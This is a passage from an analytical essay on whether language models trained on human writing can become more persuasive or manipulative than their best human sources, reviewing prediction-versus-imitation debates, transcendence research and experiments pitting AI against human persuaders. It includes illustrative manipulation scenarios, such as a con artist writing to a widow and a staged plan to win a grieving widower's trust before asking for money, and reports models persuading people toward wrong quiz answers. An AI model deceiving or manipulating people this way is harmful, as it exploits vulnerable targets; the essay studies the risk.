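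Fine-tuning is like raising the third writer's share of the training text in the example to nearly 100%. The result is still consistent with a cap, because the losing humans were also imitating Rushdie and nobody compared the model with Rushdie himself, but it is hard to reconcile with a cap at the human average. The 516 general readers, who are closer to the people a manipulator would write to, preferred the chatbots' prose even before the fine-tuning, although they agreed little with one another.

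A model steered in these ways is therefore capped at the best writer it can recognise and copy. It can fail to recognise the best writer, because a prompt asking for a persuasive letter gets one that resembles letters people describe as persuasive, and those may not be the ones that worked. It can also fail to copy what made that writer successful. The third writer's 60% may come from something outside the text, such as knowing the readers personally, in which case a model that reproduced every habit of that writer's prose might do little better than the other writers.

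### Whether predicting someone takes more ability than being them

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that predicting what a person will write can be much harder than writing it. He therefore considered it a mistake to treat prediction as a kind of copying, which is the assumption behind the argument so far.

His simplest example is a web page listing products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Someone can write "2021, 43, 47" by picking 43 and 47 and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right sees 2021 first and has to find the factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer's computer can still multiply them instantly, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover them from the product. A model that predicted the page perfectly would therefore need an ability to factor large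 numbers that the page's author lacked.

Yudkowsky made the same point about mistakes. An actress who knew you well enough to foresee your errors could reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as you are. He also borrowed OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's description of text as the shadow of the processes that cause it. The results section of a scientific paper, for example, depends on how the experiment came out, so predicting it requires knowing some of what the scientists were trying to discover, as well as how scientists write.

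Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that training on human text does not cap a model at human level, but he thought much of Yudkowsky's reasoning was wrong. The examples show what a *perfect* predictor would need. Perfectly predicting the signals from a person's retina would also require understanding nearly everything observable, yet human brains plausibly learn by predicting their senses and get by without that understanding. A real model has limited computing power and uses it where it reduces the penalty most. It will probably never learn to factor huge numbers, since that would take an enormous amount of computation and improve its predictions on very few pages. Kulveit argued that, for the same reason, the actress would gain little from trying to predict someone's random slips, and that the easiest way to predict their systematic errors may be to reason as they do and make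 the same errors.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been attacking a narrower claim, that AIs which only imitate human text can't get any smarter than that text. Kulveit agreed that this claim is false. Another participant illustrated the remaining dispute with a game of rock paper scissors in which your opponent shows you their move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is very hard. But a program can win a third of its games by guessing, without learning anything about codebreaking.

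Kulveit seems right that the argument shows only that training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. We have to test a particular model to find out how far it gets.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on the task language models are trained on. Sixty participants guessed each token of web pages before seeing it and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3 did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each and still scored around the human average. The gap was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only whole words, so part of the models' advantage may come from familiarity with tokens.

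On this evidence, models became better than people at predicting text when they were still small and wrote badly, so superhuman prediction doesn't make a model superhuman at what the text is about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they have memorised more facts than any person, and that they could do so and still be poor at planning. Planning matters to a con artist, who has to prepare for a request well before making it.

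An experiment by Jiao and colleagues shows that a model can contain more knowledge than the person it is imitating has. They studied Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of a given rating, to see whether it still tracks the board accurately when it imitates a beginner. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, whatever rating the model was given. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns that activity into a move, and the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14% to 83%. Information about the threats was evidently present in the model even when it played like a weak player who misses them. But Maia-2 had also trained on strong players' games and could have learned about the threats from those, so the experiment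 doesn't show that a model can know more than everyone whose games or writing it was trained on.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" describes what it was trained to do, but doesn't tell us what goes on inside it while it predicts. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children. The comparison shows that a predictor need not be shallow, but not how deep any actual model is.

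### Predicting the victim

Suppose the training data includes an email exchange between a con artist and a widow. Because the model has to predict both sides, it can learn what con artists write and how the widow reacts, including which excuse she accepts and which one makes her mention that her son is a lawyer. The con artist also had to guess her reactions, but only well enough to choose his next message, whereas training penalises the model for every word of hers that it fails to predict.

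In principle, then, a model can learn more from predicting the victim than from imitating the con artist. Prediction could also help it recognise good writing. If the model that copies three writers equally can also predict reliably which letters will work on a given reader, a program could have it draft ten letters, predict the reader's response to each, and send the most promising one. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten is in the third writer's style, so the success rate would be at least about 59%, even if nobody told the model which writer was best. The rate could be higher, because some of the third writer's letters will suit this reader better than others.

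Kulveit's objection has some force here in practice. Whether the widow pays may depend on a phone call from her sister that isn't mentioned in the emails, and then even a very skilled model couldn't predict her decision from the text. A model with limited capacity may also learn how people usually reply instead of working out what this widow believes, because that takes less capacity. The models that Shen and colleagues tested barely beat guessing the average change in belief. Real victims' replies are also scarce. Many of the published exchanges with scammers come from hobbyists who pretend to be fooled to waste the scammer's time, so a model that learns to predict their replies is learning how people behave when they pretend to be fooled.

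It also matters whether the outcome comes before or after the text that led to it. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument observed that if records of chess games named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when told that its side was going to win. Deltas on ChangeMyView come after the arguments, so they mainly train the model to judge arguments. A newspaper story that begins with a pensioner losing her savings and then quotes the emails that fooled her trains the model to produce emails that worked. Such stories may be a small part of the web, but copying them comes closest to learning what succeeds.

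### The case that imitation still has a ceiling

The best-known recent defence of a ceiling is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but they think it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They do not claim that imitation stops at the human average.

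"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, gives several reasons why training on human text limits what AI can do. High-quality human text is running out, and by definition it doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. A model trained on human reasoning also inherits its mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and correcting it would have taken experiments as well as better arguments. Human ratings don't remove the limit, because raters who judge an answer before seeing its results can't reward a strategy whose merits they don't recognise. Silver has also said, in a talk reported by Physics World, that giving AI what people already know does not answer "the deepest question", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

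They propose letting AI systems act and learn from the results. They cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on the work of human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a proof checker to catch its mistakes, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Results from 2026 are a harder test of this view. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the models began answering long-standing questions one after another once the company moved to a better pretrained model. Nobody had answered these questions before, so the models can't have copied the answers. AI has therefore gone beyond human knowledge in at least one field, and the dispute is about which part of training was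 responsible.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that a model's abilities come mainly from training a better predictor on a very large body of data, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what is already there. His evidence is the average prediction penalty on text held back from training, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and has now fallen below 0.8. The model behind the mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40% with GPT-4 to 47% with that model, which looks like a modest change given the large difference in ability.

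If Pachocki is right, Silver and Sutton underestimated what a predictor can learn from mostly human data. They also wrote that progress from such data was "demonstrably slowing", and OpenAI's penalty then fell steeply in 2026.

Other evidence favours Silver and Sutton. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the penalty hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the large gains of that period must have come almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Pachocki concedes part of this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he lists a weakness of his measure: step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering the penalty at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time companies began using more reinforcement learning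 and more computing power per answer, but not on a coding test that differs from what recent reinforcement learning has focused on. Companies made these changes within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

Pachocki uses the word "elicit" for what reinforcement learning does, which could mean two different things. A pretrained model might already produce the right proof once in a thousand attempts, in which case the later training only makes a rare success common. Or it might never produce the proof until it had practised against a checker on millions of other problems. In the first case the ability came from predicting text, and in the second it came at least as much from practice. Running the pretrained model many times on the same problems would help distinguish the two cases.

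On either account, the models that produced the new mathematics had training that went beyond imitation. They are good evidence that an AI that starts by copying people need not stay at their level, but weak evidence that it could surpass them by copying alone, as the reading-alone version of Hinton's argument assumes.

Silver and Sutton list sales, profit and likes among the real-world signals that could serve as rewards, and all three partly measure success at influencing people. Their objection to human raters is also weaker for persuasion. A rater who approves a plan for a new battery can be wrong about whether the battery will work, but when the aim is to convince the rater, a rating of how convinced they are measures the outcome directly. A company that rewards its chatbot for answers people find convincing is therefore already training it on results, whether or not it means to teach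 persuasion.

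## How a model can outdo everyone it learned from

Rewards may not be the only way for a model to surpass the best human it learned from. The proof that a faithful copy can't beat its best source depends on several conditions, and when one fails, a model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outdo all of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. In skill denoising, the writers' separate mistakes cancel out. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever writer knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single writer had all of.

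Each of these is supported by some mathematics and by experiments on chess or invented facts. None of those experiments measured persuasion, so extending their results to manipulation is conjecture, much more plausible in some cases than in others.

### Learning from wrong answers

Hinton has argued that mistakes in training data can cancel out. In *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, an episode of Sana's podcast, the interviewer asked whether language models were missing the self-play that had taken AlphaGo beyond human experts. Hinton thought they might be, but he didn't think self-play was "entirely necessary". He described training a network to recognise handwritten digits when half the answers in its training data were wrong, and said it got down to "5% error or less". He compared it to a student who dismisses half of an adviser's remarks as rubbish, listens to the rest, and ends up smarter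 than the adviser.

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which Hinton co-wrote, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a small network on 50,000 images of digits. With correct labels, it misread 1.01% of new images. The researchers then changed half the labels to a wrong digit chosen at random. They did this once, before training began, so the network never saw the correct labels for those images. Its error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

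When 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 20% of the images of a 7 are still labelled 7, while each of the nine wrong digits appears on only about 9% of them. A network that learned these frequencies exactly would give 7 a probability of only 0.2, but it would be right every time, because a digit reader outputs its most probable answer. The correct label only has to be more common than any other, and in this set-up it is until 90% of the labels are wrong, when all ten are equally common.

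Rolnick, Veit and colleagues came very close to that limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one, so the right digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit had 9.9%. Their network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly, although training with so many wrong labels took more data.

Hinton's comparison to a student is therefore slightly misleading, because a student judges what the adviser says, while the network can rely on something more like counting. Guan and colleagues point out that this works provided the teacher's errors are random. If a teacher labelled most 7s as 1s, the network would learn to label them as 1s too.

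The same condition helps reconcile this argument with Hinton's remark on *StarTalk* that a program copying Go experts will never get much better than they are. Copying could remove the experts' occasional slips, which differ from one expert to the next, but it would keep any misunderstanding they all share.

### A chess program that beat its teachers

The idea of transcendence comes from a chess experiment. Zhang and colleagues took games from Lichess, a free chess site with records of about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained small language models to predict the games one character at a time. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and another on players up to 1500. (A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%.) The training data contained only the written moves and the result, without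 the board or the rules.

Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different levels. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, where the models almost always played their most probable move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, which reproduces the frequencies of human moves, they didn't surpass the best of those players.

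A weak player may make sensible moves for half an hour and then leave the queen where a pawn can take it. Different players blunder in different positions, so the sensible move is often still the most common one. Lowering the temperature removes many of the blunders, which made a large difference in a few positions and little in most. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of its moves ranked best by Stockfish rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

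The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves varied less as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The better players may share their remaining errors, such as misjudging the same kind of endgame, and a vote among them would not correct shared errors. This is still a hypothesis, since it rests on three models and on positions common enough to measure, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

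The general condition is short. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the reply for which *f*(*y*|*x*), the writers' average probability, is highest. Call a model that does this *f*ₘₐₓ. Zhang and colleagues proved that every sufficiently low temperature beats every writer if and only if

*R*(*f*ₘₐₓ) > the largest of *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ

For a model to outdo everyone it learned from, always giving the most common reply has to succeed more often than the best writer does. This condition provably holds for a single expert who sometimes answers at random and otherwise gives the best answer, so a model trained only on that expert can outperform them.

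Abreu and colleagues tested how far this can go in a world where they controlled who knew what. They invented about 25,000 people, places and other things with made-up names, and connected them by 54,500 facts, such as where somebody died. They then simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts, held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others, and wrote paragraphs about this world. After training on the writing of 100 such experts, GPT-2, an early language model, answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 spread their answers over many different names.

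### When persuaders share a mistake

Suppose a reader raises an objection, and only one of the usual replies will persuade them. Writers give that reply 40% of the time and each of six replies that fail 10% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies also succeeds 40% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, to 0.16 for the good reply and 0.01 for each of the others, and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the success rate to about 73%. A model that always gives the most common reply succeeds every time, even though most of the replies it learned from failed.

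Now suppose that the 60% who fail all use the same cliché. A model that copies people faithfully still succeeds 40% of the time. But at a temperature of 0.5 its success rate falls to 31%, and a model that always picks the most common reply never succeeds. Lowering the temperature makes a model pick the most common reply more often, whether or not that reply is good.

So it matters a lot whether people who try to influence others make different mistakes or the same ones. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) had laypeople and professionals who advise political campaigns on messaging predict the effects of 172 campaign messages. Both groups did barely better than chance.

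It may still be possible to learn persuasion from people who judge it this poorly, because a group can be more accurate than its members if they don't all make the same mistakes, as in the digit experiments. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of picking the better of two messages, and their errors are independent. A majority will pick the better one about 90% of the time.

People's errors are often shared, at least partly. Bowen (2022) analysed predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* and found that the predictions were biased as well as noisy. The scientists did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention will have no effect. Some shared biases would do a persuader little harm. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics, practitioners and laypeople all overestimated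 how well a set of messages would work, but someone who overrates every message equally can still pick the best one.

Other shared biases affect which argument people choose. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, proposed that political advocates spontaneously argue from their own moral values instead of their audience's. A campaigner who supports same-sex marriage because of equality will tend to argue from equality, as will most other campaigners. Yet according to The Week's *Study*, conservatives became more likely to support same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were patriotic Americans. If most letters on this subject appeal to equality, a low-temperature model will too, and more consistently than the campaigners did.

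This is plausibly a real case of the failing cliché, but it hasn't been established. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes the early findings as mixed, and as inconclusive on whether conservatives really are unmoved by arguments from values like fairness.

Professional swindlers may do better than campaigners here, since they reuse the lines that make them money. But a trick, unlike a strong chess move, works less well as it becomes common. The letter from a foreign prince with a fortune to share became a joke because so many people had received it.

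Votes also add up differently for letters than for chess moves. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so players with the same idea choose the same move, whereas writers with the same idea choose different words. Suppose 40% of writers have the right idea but open their replies in eight different ways, at 5% each, while 10% use a failing cliché that always opens with the same words. A model that picks the most common word at each step will start on the cliché, although four times as many writers had the better idea. Turning down the temperature won't fix this, but a program could avoid it by drawing many replies, grouping them by meaning and choosing the largest group.

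Even when denoising works, it may not make a persuader much more effective. The example assumed one reply that always succeeds and others that always fail. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviewed how different versions of a message compare and found that the differences are generally small and vary a lot from case to case. If the best available reply persuades 12% of readers and the others persuade 10%, a model that always gives the best one still persuades only 12%.

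### Drawing on specialists

Voting works poorly when most people are wrong about something, but a model can still do well if the few who know better do most of the writing. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because those are the people who write about them. For the same reason, it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer, so it can be wrong when the people who write about a subject are wrong.

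This breaks a different condition of the proof, the one that each writer's share of the text is the same in every situation. Let *g*(*a*|*x*) be the probability that writer *a* is the one writing in situation *x*, and let *r*ₓ(*a*) be that writer's success rate there. For two writers, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues proved that a faithful copy can beat both of them only if

average over *x* of [*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)] × [*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*)] > 0

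That is, whoever writes more in a given situation must tend to be the one who does better there.

Suppose a fundraiser named Ana persuades 60% of pensioners and 20% of students, while another named Ben persuades 20% of pensioners and 60% of students. With equal numbers of pensioners and students, each has an overall success rate of 40%. If they each write half the letters to each group, a model that imitates their letters also succeeds 40% of the time. But if Ana writes 90% of the letters to pensioners and Ben writes 90% of those to students, the model will imitate Ana nine times in ten when writing to a pensioner and succeed 56% of the time (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%). The same is true for students, so the model beats both fundraisers at an ordinary temperature, with no voting. If each instead wrote 90% of the letters to the group they were worse at persuading, the model would succeed only 24%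 of the time.

The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. If Ana were better than Ben with everybody and also wrote most of the letters, the average would be positive, but the copy still couldn't beat Ana.

Abreu and colleagues divided the facts in their invented world into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. A setting called α controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With α at 1, an expert who knew a tenth of a subject wrote down each of its facts with 10% probability. With α at 0.8, the probability rose to 28%, so the expert wrote much more about things outside that expertise. The model's accuracy improved as α increased, and with enough experts it became nearly perfect.

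Keeping track of who said what also helps. Guan and colleagues' paper opened with the digit experiment, but its main subject was diagnosing eye disease from images on which doctors agreed with one another just 55.4% of the time. The researchers trained a network to predict each of 31 doctors' opinions separately, and then to learn how much weight to give each prediction. This gave better diagnoses than training on the doctors' average opinion. The weights depended on how well each doctor's predicted opinion helped to match the *other* doctors' opinions, so nobody had to tell the network who was right. A language model that distinguishes between the writers it learned from, as Andreas's small network did, could in principle benefit similarly.

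It is hard to say whether skilled manipulators write more than unskilled ones, and the answer probably depends on the kind of manipulation. Sending spam costs almost nothing, so a spammer whom everyone ignores can produce far more text than a patient fraudster with a dozen victims. The fraudster's best letters are also private. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* gives some reason to doubt that better persuaders write more, since intellectually humble people may well post less about politics than people who are sure they are right. Cunningham likewise warns that on partisan questions and conspiracy theories the most talkative people can be the least accurate.

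But the formula requires people to write more *where they do better*, which is more plausible than the best manipulators writing the most overall. Someone who makes a living by scamming lonely people on dating sites has little reason to start writing to pension funds. Advertisers hire copywriters who have sold similar products before. People whose income depends on results tend to stay in the line of work that pays them, so the text they produce is specialised too.

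A model that learned from many specialist manipulators could be a better all-round manipulator than any of them. This alone would not make it better than the best specialist at any one kind of manipulation, such as romance fraud. Cunningham distinguishes beating the best person overall from beating the best person on each question, and argues that neither reducing noise nor combining what specialists know is enough for the second. A victim would still face something like a good human specialist in whatever weakness they have, which is bad because few people ever attract such a specialist's attention.

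### Combining what no one person knew

To outdo the specialists, a model would have to combine knowledge from several of them. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which awards that writer has won, but neither knows both. The model has to combine the two facts to say which awards the film's writer has won, which neither expert could do alone.

The situations in the test never occur in the training data. Formally, supp(*p*ₜₑₛₜ) ∩ supp(*p̄*) = ∅, where *p*ₜₑₛₜ is the distribution of situations in the test, *p̄* is the distribution of situations the writers faced, and "supp" means the set of situations with a probability above zero. This condition only describes the problem, and solving it requires a further assumption about how the model learns.

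Abreu and colleagues assume that a learner chooses the simplest rule that fits its training data. Say the data includes *D* different questions that each join two facts known to the same expert. The learner could memorise all *D* answers. Or it could memorise the *F* single facts and learn how to join them, at some fixed extra cost *κ*. Joining is at least as simple once

*D* ≥ *F* + *κ*

and a learner that joins facts can also answer questions that cut across experts. The authors proved this for an idealised learner that picks between two kinds of lookup table. Real networks seem to have some preference for simplicity, but nothing in the proof guarantees that they will behave like this.

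The experiment suggests that models join facts from different experts only up to a point. A model with about a billion connection strengths trained on all the single facts and on 80,000 questions that joined two facts. Since the invented world had only about 54,500 facts, an ideal learner should have preferred joining them unless that was much harder. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that cut across experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses a common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. The model got over 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate step, such as naming the film's writer before the award, because this split a question no single expert could answer into two that individual experts could.

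To manipulate someone, a model might combine what a counsellor, a salesman and a neighbour know. The counsellor knows that new widowers often miss being needed. The salesman knows that people who have done a small favour are more willing to do a larger one. The neighbour knows that this particular widower used to restore boats with his wife. Together, these facts suggest sending him a letter asking his advice about a rotten hull and another some weeks later asking for money, a plan none of the three would have thought of alone.

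Current models can probably combine knowledge in this way, since they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. What the neighbour knows would rarely be in the training data, but the widower may mention it himself in conversation. It is still uncertain whether pieces of knowledge about influence fit together as facts about films do, because a favour that works on most people may offend the widower, whereas the screenwriter's award is the same whoever asks.

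Techniques can also weaken each other. In experiments on topics such as railway construction and health checks, *The paradox of argument strength* found that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made the whole less persuasive. People seemed to average the arguments instead of adding them up. A manipulator who combined three tricks might therefore do worse than one who used only the best of them, particularly if the target saw through one and became suspicious of the others. A model would have to learn which combinations work, and human writers have left few records of that.

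A model might also find a pattern in human records that no human had noticed even in part. Abreu and colleagues call this skill discovery and leave it outside their framework. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers an analogy from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets without finding the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler then studied Brahe's data and found that the planets' orbits are ellipses.

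Cunningham adds that drawing out such knowledge would depend on how the model is prompted. Suppose a model has learned the true motion of Venus from old observations made by astronomers who believed a wrong theory. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as those astronomers would, using the wrong theory. Asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the right position. Similarly, a model asked how to win over a suspicious customer may repeat the advice in sales manuals, yet show a better understanding of customers when it has to write a customer's reply. When he wrote, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way, and for persuasion the idea remains speculative.

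### What chess players learn by losing

Chess players usually find out within the hour whether their moves worked. Someone who keeps leaving the queen undefended keeps losing, and eventually takes more care. This is partly why the most common move in a position tends to be a decent one. A model run at low temperature favors the most common moves, so it benefits from what players learned by losing.

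People who write to influence others usually get much less correction than chess players do. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied a large archive of experiments that political campaigns had run on their own advertisements. They found it difficult to predict which advertisements would persuade, and common theories of persuasion were of limited help. A campaign that hasn't run such experiments can lose an election without learning whether its advertisements were to blame, and its consultants may take the same beliefs to their next client. Fraudsters get clearer feedback because they can see whether the money arrives. So cancelling out errors should work better on scam letters than on political advertising, if enough scam letters remain after the training data is cleaned.

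The missing results are a problem for researchers too. Without ratings like those on Lichess, nobody can check whether a model is more persuasive than everyone who wrote the web's advertisements and begging letters. But researchers can give a model and some human persuaders the same task with the same kind of listener, and measure whose listeners change their minds more.

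## AI against ordinary and expert human persuaders

Whether AI persuades better than people depends on which people it is compared with. The average person is the easiest to beat, and in experiments is usually someone recruited online and told to argue a case. Even an AI that faithfully imitated human writers could beat the average person if a few of those writers were very persuasive. Paying people for each success makes the test harder, since otherwise the AI might win only because the people weren't trying. The top performers from a large group are harder still to beat, as are people who persuade for a living or train for it, such as fundraisers and champion debaters.

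Premise 3 of Hinton's argument is that a model's skill is not capped at the level of the average human writer, or even the best one. Contests with ordinary people can test only the claim about the average writer. Testing the claim about the best writer requires contests with selected winners and professionals, who may still be much less skilled than the most gifted persuader alive.

### The first contests

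In 2021, IBM researchers described Project Debater, the first fully autonomous debating system. It showed promise in competitive debates but fell short of human experts, according to Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues ran 600 short debates with 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued for or against it as instructed, and then rated their agreement again. Their opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation of the person they were trying to persuade.

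GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent without these personal facts, and better with them. When GPT-4 had the facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than against a human without them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If we compare one debate of each kind and ignore ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.81 divided by 2.81).

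However, the humans in this study were weak competition, since they were ordinary participants defending a side they hadn't chosen, with no reward for winning. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had the personal facts, debating tended to harden people in the position they had been told to defend. So the human debaters GPT-4 beat were, on average, moving people away from the side they argued for. GPT-4 also wrote less than they did, because the researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences at each stage.

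About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 realised that it was an AI, but this doesn't seem to have made them harder to persuade. Participants who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they were facing a person, although some may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good.

### Hinton and the Facebook page

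In the clip that circulated in September 2025, Hinton cited studies from more than a year earlier. According to TechRadar, he said the studies had found AI to be as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better "if they can both see the person's Facebook page". He doesn't seem to have named a study, but his description closely resembles Salvi and colleagues' results. The first version of their paper, with 820 participants and nearly identical findings, came out in March 2024.

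The opponents in that study saw six survey answers rather than a Facebook page, and most people's pages reveal much more than that. The 2024 version does mention earlier research in which AI systems inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, and this may be why Hinton's account mentions Facebook.

GPT-4 did better than humans in the comparison Hinton described, in which both persuaders have the same information. The estimates imply that GPT-4's odds of persuading someone were about twice a human's when both had the personal facts. Humans who could see those facts did slightly worse than humans who couldn't, though this may have been chance.

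But Hinton's remark also suggests that AI's advantage comes from seeing the page, which the study doesn't establish. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error in that result. GPT-4's odds were an estimated 49% higher with the facts, but the plausible range ran from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the facts may have made no difference. Some of GPT-4's lead over humans may come from how well it argues with anybody.

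Hinton also described the result as skill at *manipulating* people, but Salvi and colleagues measured whether people agreed more after a debate. It would be fairer to say that GPT-4 out-argued ordinary people when both knew a few basic facts about the listener.

### Persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. During the quiz, some quiz takers chatted with a persuader randomly assigned, for each question, to promote either the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or one of 354 people who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

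Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. They would have chosen many of those answers anyway, so the baseline is the 180 people who took the quiz alone and got 70% right. When the persuader promoted wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude, so the drop was almost twice as large with Claude. When the persuader promoted right answers, accuracy rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude.

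Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave it roughly four points ahead by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude's advice 73% of the time before this happened and 61% afterwards. Resisting a human persuader in this way made almost no difference to how often people followed that person's later advice.

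This suggests that AI has a weakness at long-term deception. A swindler who needs to be believed only once can succeed even if the victim stops trusting them afterwards, but a swindle that depends on the victim's trust for months fails if that trust is lost.

The results also depended on the model. In a follow-up, quiz takers followed DeepSeek v3 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3% of the time on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans only at promoting wrong answers. Liu and colleagues didn't recruit new human persuaders for the follow-up, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude.

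The paid persuaders were motivated, but they weren't experts. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its confident tone. Claude used words like "completely" and "totally" more often, and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful.

### Why the earlier studies average out to a tie

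In December 2025, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), combined seven studies that had compared language models directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants, and they included the debates with GPT-4 and an earlier version of the quiz experiment. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference too small to tell apart from zero. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.)

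Within a few months, other researchers were reporting that AI beat human experts by a wide margin. Part of the explanation is that Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025, so the models they included ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The format also matters, because seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message, which gave the AI no chance to answer an objection. Five of those seven tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 with messages of under 200 words.

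Results also varied considerably more from study to study than chance would explain. The choice of model, the format and the subject together accounted for most of that variation, although twelve comparisons are too few to show which mattered most. AI may therefore lose to humans in some settings and win comfortably in others, even though the two tie on average.

### Debaters, tournament winners and canvassers

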